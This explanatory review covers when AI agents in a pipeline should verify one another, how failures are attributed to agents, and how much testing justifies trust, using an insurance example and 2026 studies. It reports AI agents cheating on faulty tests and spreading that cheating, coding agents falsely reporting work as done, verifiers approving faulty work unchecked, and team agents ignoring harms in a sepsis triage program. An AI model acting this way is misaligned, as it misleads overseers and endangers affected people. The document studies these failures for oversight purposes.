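Agents in a team can usually inspect one another's work, while the coordinator of a federated project often cannot inspect the participants' work. But every inspection takes time and money, and most models that researchers have tested misjudge when to inspect. They accept wrong results from other agents without checking them, and they run checks that could not change their next decision. One recent model made nearly perfect choices, but only in artificial tasks where it was given all the probabilities and costs.

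### When is a check worth its cost?

Suppose checking a limit from the extractor costs the insurer €10, an unnoticed wrong limit costs €500 on average, and the check catches 80% of wrong limits. Each check then prevents an average of €40 in losses if the extractor is wrong 10% of the time, but €4 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The break-even error rate is 2.5%, and below it the insurer saves money by trusting the extractor.

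Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive the general rule. The break-even error rate is

*μ** = κ / [λ (1 − *g*) ρ],

where κ is the cost of the check, λ the loss from a wrong result, ρ the share of incoming errors that the check catches, and *g* the rate at which the receiving component goes wrong by itself. If the decider spoils 5% of cases whatever it receives, the insurer's break-even rate rises to 2.6%, because correcting the limit is wasted effort in those cases.

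The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of ρ. If the fault is an outdated policy, ρ is zero for a check that compares the extractor's figure with the document. Anand and Singh's model includes a check that relies on a tool that sometimes deteriorates unnoticed, but the model is purely theoretical and leaves out false alarms.

AI agents often miss errors when they check their own work or another agent's. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line and check their own results. Their checks were right 93% of the time when they found an error, but only 52% of the time when they found none. In *TeamBench* (2026), separate verifier agents approved 49.4% of the faulty work on which they gave a verdict. Some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker agent's claim that it had finished.

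The timing of checks also matters. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks with checks on 4% of its steps, all near the end of the work, and 75.0% with a check every five steps. Where several agents vote, checking only close votes can miss shared errors, because these can produce unanimous wrong answers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a shared failure that affects 10% of cases and makes each agent wrong 90% of the time. In this model, unanimous answers are wrong 24% of the time, and checking only close votes leaves slightly more errors than checking the same number of cases at random.

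### Calculating trust from a track record

To use the break-even rule, the insurer has to estimate how often the extractor is wrong. A classic method comes from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers they have never met. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, score a seller with *r* good and *s* bad results at

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then averages the rates, weighting each by how well it fits the record. A seller with no record scores 0.5, and an extractor with 18 good and 2 bad results scores 19/22, or about 0.86. With only 20 results, the extractor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97%.

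A score of 0.86 implies an error rate of 14%, so the insurer should keep checking. Even an extractor with no bad results would need 39 good ones before its estimated error rate fell below 2.5%.

The score assumes that each party's chance of success is fixed, so ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the underlying model static. But a hosted AI model can change overnight. To account for changing behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old results each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the extractor scores 0.88 if its two bad results came first and 0.73 if they came last. But forgetting also discards good evidence. With this factor, the score can never exceed 11/12, so the estimated error rate never falls below 8% and the insurer would never stop checking. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which applies the beta score to negotiating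 language models, has the same upper limit.

A party can also build a good score in order to abuse it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other.

Occasional spot checks limit this kind of damage. If the insurer spot-checked one claim in ten and an extractor suddenly got every limit wrong, a perfect check would expose the fault after about ten claims. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring. It studies a strategy that checks a partner every time until the partner has behaved well often enough, then checks only at random. In its mathematical model of competing strategies, this trust supports cooperation best when checking takes a lot of resources and the temptation to cheat is strong. It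 also helps partners keep cooperating after honest mistakes, because a mistake nobody checks provokes no retaliation.

Separate scores also don't measure how often two extractors fail together, and the results may be mislabelled. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its code to the wrong place and reported "Done." A system that relied on such reports would count this as a good result.

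### Trust at second hand

If the insurer has no record for a new extractor, it can ask another company's agent. Jøsang and Ismail discount such reports according to the reporting agent's reputation. Suppose that agent has 18 good and 2 bad results with the insurer, and it also reports 18 good and 2 bad results for the extractor. The insurer then counts the report as about 5.2 good results and 0.6 bad ones, which gives the extractor a score of 0.80.

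An agent that does good work may not report honestly. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps separate ratings for an agent's work and for its reliability as a reporter. Reports must also be independent. If three agents pass on the same observation, adding up their reports counts it three times.

In the simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), pooled ratings were within 0.017 of faulty agents' true accuracy on average, and the system detected 95% of agents that changed their behaviour during a run. Agents that gave honest agents falsely low ratings did little harm while they were a minority, but the system's performance fell sharply once they were not. The system also had to keep sending some work to low-rated agents, because agents received new ratings only when they did new work.

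### How trust forms and breaks

Language models seldom calculate such scores, so researchers have to infer their trust from what they do. Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much less a model checks a teammate once it knows the teammate's record. (The co-failure study was by a different Chen.)

In the experiment, four agents must escape a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent knows only its own puzzle, which gives one part. It can see which agents support an answer for the other parts, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve someone else's puzzle, or enter a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that entered it. If nobody enters a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. The tested model plays three of the agents, and a script controls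 the fourth, called D.

Some models check often by default, so Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share of those checks aimed at D.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks after D erred in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
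| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models made roughly 60 to 85% fewer checks when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini made about 40% fewer, though Chen's paper is inconsistent on whether this drop is statistically significant. The number of checks by Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

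After D made an early error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D. Chen reports that the two Claude models instead rechecked the whole team, including agents that had never erred. The figures support this for Opus, which made about 1.6 checks per game on the other agents' puzzles, compared with 1.2 when D was always right. Sonnet, however, made no more checks after the error than when D was always right. Wider suspicion may be reasonable, because the agents are never told that D was wrong. When an agent dies after entering a bad password, the survivors know that part of it was wrong but not which part.

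The timing of errors mattered more than their number. When D erred in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D in the games where D was right. When D erred in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. A beta score would be the same in both cases. With a forgetting factor, it would be lower for the scattered errors because one of them is more recent. Chen suggests that the models remember past games as a short narrative, which describes D as unreliable after two consecutive errors but not after two separate ones.

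This finding has limits. Clustering the errors changed which agents the models checked but barely changed the total number of checks. When the cluster came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after scattered errors. Each condition with errors had ten runs per model, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and newer models have since replaced all six.

### How cheating spreads

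Misconduct, like false claims, can spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

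Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked code as "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the jump from 7 to 94%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone raised cheating among single agents to 44%. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96%. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose rate rose from 17 to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

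Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission to cheat. When they were also told, in a note, that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because seeing honest neighbours fail the test also made agents more likely to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second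 problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

### When every agent leaves the checking to others

A team can also fail because each agent assumes that the overall result is someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and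 cost.

Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

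Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often and so noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to a colleague. On average across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs that matched on whether agents tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was only 4 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it. The researchers also did not assign these behaviours at random, and the language model that identified them knew how each run had ended.

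The table shows how much each arrangement improved safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 | +9 |

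The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, and the manager wrote the document before dividing up the work. This combination did not fully close the gap on the news task. The lead restored testing and repair, while the document seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

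### The costs of acceptance and suspicion

Uncritical acceptance does the most damage when a wrong answer looks normal. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), the model Gemma 4 31B was right 90.4% of the time with reliable colleagues and 11.6% with colleagues whose replies were misaligned. A general notice that colleagues might be unreliable raised accuracy with misaligned colleagues only to 13.8%. When colleagues missed requests, the model took more rounds but still reached 87.5%, which suggests it recovered from failures it could see. One reason for such acceptance, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, even when the prompt comes from another agent.

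Suspicion can also lead agents to make mistakes. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly. When that agent warned the others honestly, 44% of the agents that voiced doubt entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that voiced none. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator rejected a subordinate's correct answer that a novel was published in 2016 because it "remembered" 2022.

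Constant checking can also prevent a decision. In Chen's game, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived least often, 44% of the time compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of Gemini's deaths (99%) came from rounds in which nobody entered a password. The game charges for every check and punishes delay with death, so this result does not show that heavy checking is always harmful. A more suspicious model would be better suited to a workflow in which errors do much more harm than delays.

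To tell whether a model trusts too much or too little, researchers need to know the best choice. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 short scenarios with stated probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. Each scenario required three consecutive decisions about whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do without it. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

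The models often bought tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. The models skipped useful tests less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so the most, in 8 of 42 scenarios.

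A model can make both kinds of mistake. Sonnet 5 took the option that was cheapest at that moment in 14 of 15 scenarios where giving a partner work and learning from the outcome would have been worthwhile. But when matching scenarios offered the same information as a separate audit, it bought the audit in all seven. The number of checks a model makes is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges its partners.

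Better information about partners does not by itself make agents trust them to the right degree. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that, on one set of questions, most models could use past results to identify the most reliable of four colleagues more than 90% of the time. But when Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities of their partners' states in 24 scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes and made five new ones.

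## Can the component that caused a failure be identified afterwards?

When a payment turns out to be wrong, the insurer needs to know which agent to repair or trust less. On a standard benchmark, the best methods of 2026 use the record of a failed run to identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time and the exact step that went wrong just under half the time. Replaying the run with one step corrected gives stronger evidence, but only if the insurer can restore the system to its earlier state and repeat the replay many times.

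### Three questions about one failure

The cause of a failure can mean the place where the first error appeared, the error whose correction would have changed the outcome, or the party responsible. These can differ, as in this log of an underpayment.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | Notes the customer's postcode wrongly |
| 2 | Retriever | Returns the old policy, which nobody has marked as out of date |
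| 3 | Extractor | Copies the €5,000 limit |
| 4 | Decider | Pays €5,000 of the €6,000 claim |

The wrong postcode is the first error, but correcting it would not change the payment, while correcting step 2 would. Yet the retriever returned a genuine document, so the insurer might reasonably blame people who do not appear in the log, such as the archive staff who left the old version unmarked or the manager who approved a pipeline in which no agent checks the version.

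Failure attribution is the task of tracing a failed run to its cause. Most benchmarks for it define the cause as the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. By this definition, the responsible agent is the one that took that step, which here would be the retriever.

### Reading the log

Much of this research starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and have short logs, averaging 9 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams and average 52 steps. The original tests questioned a language model in three ways:

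- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model goes through the log in order and decides at each step whether it is the decisive error.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step is left.

Binary search needs six decisions to find the step that caused a failure in a 52-step log, but one wrong decision permanently excludes that step. If each decision is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time.

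*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran the three methods with two newer models and compared them with their own method. CoLFA starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs and through numbers, names and quotations that recur in earlier steps. In the insurer's log, it would trace the €5,000 from the payment to the extractor and then to the old policy. The model is given the linked steps in detail and the rest only in outline. The ranges in the table cover the results from the two newer models.

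| Method | Right agent | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 60–61% | 13–24% | 3% | 8,000 |
| Step by step | 45–47% | 33–36% | 19–21% | 32,000–111,000 |
| Binary search | 41–52% | 5–37% | 10–12% | 15,000 |
| CoLFA | 65–66% | 52–55% | 28–29% | 7,000 |

Stronger models do better on the long logs. A method that examines the log in several rounds found the right step in 36% of the long logs when used with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39% without a special method, though apparently it was tested on only 28 of the long logs. Since 2025, step accuracy has roughly doubled on short logs and quadrupled on long ones.

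These scores may still overstate how well the methods work. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each Who&When task, which the insurer might have only after a customer complained. They withheld the answers on LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step in 22 to 24% of those runs and came within five steps in 33 to 36%. Its average miss was about 35 steps. A model that read the whole log at once found the right step about 1% of the time.

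Zheng and colleagues argue that small models' internal activity contains more information about errors than their answers do. When asked, none of the seven small models they tested found the step that caused the failure in more than 24% of the short logs. A simple classifier that read the same models' internal activity found it in 37 to 48%. But the classifier was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the models were not, so it may partly have learned where errors usually fall. It also would not work on the insurer's rented models, because it needs access to their internal activity.

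### What a high score can hide

A method can score well without examining the failure. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always blames the last step, and it was right 67 to 96% of the time on three sets of simulated customer-service runs. In most of these failures, the agent had stopped too early. No single step had made success impossible, so the researchers by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

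The convention affected the scores of even those models that read the logs. On one set of airline tasks, a model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% once the researchers told it to name the point of giving up, because many of its earlier "wrong" answers had answered a different question. This problem is much smaller on Who&When, where always choosing the best fixed position is right 16% of the time on short logs and 12% on long ones. CoLFA's accuracy is clearly higher than both figures.

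Planting an error in a run avoids disputes over what caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error and lets the agent continue, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known faults. However, planting can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of its agent systems the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%.

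Models trained on labeled examples of planted errors scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while untrained ones lost at most 9. A company that trains a fault-finder on planted errors could therefore find that it doesn't work on errors that occur naturally.

The best method can also differ between planted and natural failures. On a benchmark called AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier each found 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier found more of the planted errors than GPT-4.1 (65.7% against 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The insurer's failures are natural, so it could choose the wrong tool if it relied on the overall score.

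### When experts disagree

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step in 289 logs that they thought had contributed to failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable plan. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. It argues that models look poor at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. The tested models found many of the experts' different answers when asked several times.

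People agree much more when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* classified failures on a software benchmark by type of cause, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.929. The best AI judge, which could run the code and tests, agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

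### Replaying the run with one step corrected

A replay tests directly whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated online shop whose exact state they could restore at any step. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The original agent then carries on from there five times. In five further replays it carries on from its own original action, as a placebo. The score is

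causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action.

Agents sometimes recovered without help in Canale and Soulis's replays, as they had in the *MASIF* replays. Replays from a randomly chosen step, with nothing corrected, succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the study kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections to a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one leads to success, without subtracting such recoveries. If each attempt had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 62% of the time.

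ReplayRCA tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest score was 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant. There were five failures that no model repaired.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the best of these corrections succeeded in all five replays, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised success from none to three in five. Correcting either step is defensible, but a benchmark with one label would mark one of them wrong. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and lowered success from three in five to none.

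A model's agreement with other models about where an error occurred is a poor guide to its ability to repair the error. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair.

### Why replays are uncertain

Five replays of a single failure give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. If three succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95%. Replay is also least informative for failures that seldom recur. Canale and Soulis tried to collect cases from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only three repeated failures in 210 attempts. In replays of those three, the agent succeeded 60 to 80% of the time without any correction. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may be ones that seldom recur.

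The restored state may also be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from the middle of runs and restored each one five times. A script played the agent, and its tools failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too made every replay match the original run.

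Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed this problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test, and nobody has measured their effect on agents run by language models. But none of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed has a reported measure of how closely its replays match the original run. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, so the insurer would have to compare success rates over many replays.

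### Several causes at once

Correcting one step may not reveal the cause if two errors are each enough to produce the failure. Suppose the extractor works from the old policy and the decider also wrongly caps every payment at €5,000. Correcting either error alone leaves the customer €1,000 short, so a replay that corrects one step at a time would identify neither agent as a cause.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame among errors using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the improvement that each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. If the insurer has to correct both the extractor and the decider, only the second correction helps, whichever order it chooses, so each error gets half the blame. But the errors would also get half each if correcting either one were enough. The insurer would still have to test the combinations to learn whether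 it must repair both agents or only one. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, tests of this method have so far used only two artificial models of cause and effect.

### Separating new errors from inherited ones

An agent can also do badly only because it received bad input. One way to allow for this is to compare the failed run with a healthy run of the same task and subtract the decline that an agent inherited:

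*r* = Δ*h*_own − *w* Δ*h*_upstream.

Here Δ*h* is the decline in an agent's work, and *w* is the share of the upstream agent's decline that normally carries over to the next agent. Suppose the retriever's work declines by 0.6 and the extractor's by 0.7. If *w* is 0.9, the extractor inherited 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) of its decline and added 0.16, so the retriever is more likely to be the source of the failure.

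Yu and colleagues used this method in their tests of REPA and located a disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they picked the agent with the largest local change. The method detects agents that have got worse, but an agent can cause a failure without getting worse. It would miss the outdated policy, because the retriever would return the same document in the healthy run and show no decline.

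### What the log leaves out

All of these methods depend on the available records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete records and systems that researchers can rerun. Canale and Soulis cite it as evidence that complete records and the ability to rerun a system both make attribution more accurate.

If another company runs the retriever, the insurer cannot count on having a complete log or being able to replay the failure exactly. The insurer's log might show the request and the returned policy, but not the other versions the retriever found or the rule it used to choose among them. The insurer also cannot restore the other company's archive as it was at the time of the failure, and the model may have changed since then. It could still substitute the current policy for the returned one and rerun its own extractor and decider.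 If this produced the correct payment, the insurer would know that the error came from the returned document, but not whether the other company's model, search engine or archive staff had caused it.

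## How much testing would justify trust in the whole system?

After repairing the agent that caused a wrong payment, the insurer has to decide how many correct payments would justify relying on the system again. About 300 test claims handled correctly in a row support a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 support a rate below one in 10,000. No feasible amount of testing supports the one-in-a-billion rates that aviation requires. The test claims also have to resemble those in real use, and the result may no longer hold after a change to any component.

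### The rule of three

If the system pays each claim wrongly with the same probability *p*, and the claims are independent, the chance that *n* claims all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

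*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the insurer needs 30,000 trials without a failure, since 3/30,000 = 1/10,000. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 trials.

Putting an upper bound on an error rate takes more evidence than making a best estimate of it. Under the beta score, an extractor's estimated error rate falls below 2.5% after 39 good results, but it takes about 120 good results to set an upper bound of 2.5%.

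If the insurer tests the whole pipeline, the number of trials it needs does not depend on how many components the system has. Testing the components separately takes more trials, because their failure rates can add up. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000 for a chain of three agents, the insurer would have to show that each agent fails at most once in 30,000 cases, which takes at least 90,000 trials per agent without a failure. Those trials would also not reveal the outdated policy, whereas a test of the whole pipeline could, if the person checking the payment knew which policy was in force.

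### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

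Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough to make it practical. Reliability growth models use the improvement after each repair to predict how reliable the software will become. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Engineers also cannot calculate the failure rate of a redundant system by simply multiplying the failure rates of its versions, because the versions may not fail independently.

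Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance that *n* clean hours will be followed by *m* more is

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

A clean record therefore gives only a 50% chance that the next run of the same length will also be clean. After 30,000 clean claims, the insurer could be 95% sure only that about the next 1,600 would be clean.

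These results are less discouraging for slow systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so engineers can seldom test it much faster than it flies. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to meet the same target. The insurer receives claims minutes apart and can replay thousands of old ones in parallel. But somebody has to work out the correct payment for each one. At ten minutes per claim, 30,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

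Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should measure software reliability where they can. Measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case, so safety standards are unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### One component, two failure rates

An upper bound from testing applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. For the bound to hold in real use, the insurer has to draw its test claims at random from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use. In this example, the insurer takes over an older company with more handwritten policies, so the operational profile changes and the earlier bound no longer applies, even though the extractor stays the same.

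| | Typed policies | Policies with handwritten amendments | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor's failure rate | 0.1% | 10% | – |
| Share of claims before the takeover | 99% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of claims after the takeover | 70% | 30% | 3.1% |

Before the takeover, a test of 300 random claims would show no failures 55% of the time, and the insurer would then correctly conclude that the failure rate was below 1%. After the takeover, the same extractor's failure rate is three times that bound. The test would have included only about three handwritten amendments, and three trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. If the insurer had tested 300 policies of each kind, it would have found the weakness and could have estimated the failure rate for any mix.

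In a pipeline, the extractor's operational profile also depends on what the retriever sends it, so hand-picked test documents are a poor substitute.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the answers used for marking also have to be right. Benchmarks don't always meet this condition. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Agents' measured accuracy was considerably higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50.

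### Why repeated runs count for less

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of those 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs per agent. If an agent passed all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its failure rate. But if an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the four repeat runs add no information about other tasks. There are then only 26 independent trials, and the upper bound is 11%.

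Most agents are somewhere in between. Kohli's formula for panels of judges also applies to repeated runs on one input. If the correlation between two runs is 0.5, five runs count as 1.7 independent trials, and the upper bound for the 130 runs is about 7%. The correlation can be high, since most pairs of model and task in HEPToolBench gave the same verdict every time.

Repeated runs on the same claim are the right way to measure an agent's consistency, but to support a conclusion about its failure rate in use, the insurer would do better to run 130 different claims once each.

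### What restarts the count

The rule of three also assumes that *p* stays fixed. A model update can change how the extractor reads documents. A new retriever can send it longer excerpts, and a reworded prompt can change which figures it copies. A storm can fill the queue with flood claims, which were rare in the test. After any of these changes, the old trials no longer represent the system's current behaviour.

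Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse in early 2026 although the underlying model had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three separate product changes. In one, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. In another, on 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

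The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reported that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. A user who checked only the model's name and version would have seen no reason to test again.

The law does not always require a new assessment when the statistical evidence no longer applies. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the EU's AI Act requires one for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Many retrainings and recalibrations do not meet this definition but still change how far users should rely on the output.

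The insurer may not have to repeat all its testing after every update. It could run the old and new versions on the same *n* claims and compare the payments. If they all match, the versions probably differ on at most 3/*n* of claims, so the insurer can add that figure to the old upper bound. With 3,000 matching payments, the bound rises by 0.1 percentage points. The insurer doesn't have to work out the correct payments again, but someone would have to examine any mismatches, including those caused by ordinary variation between runs.

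### How often hosted models change

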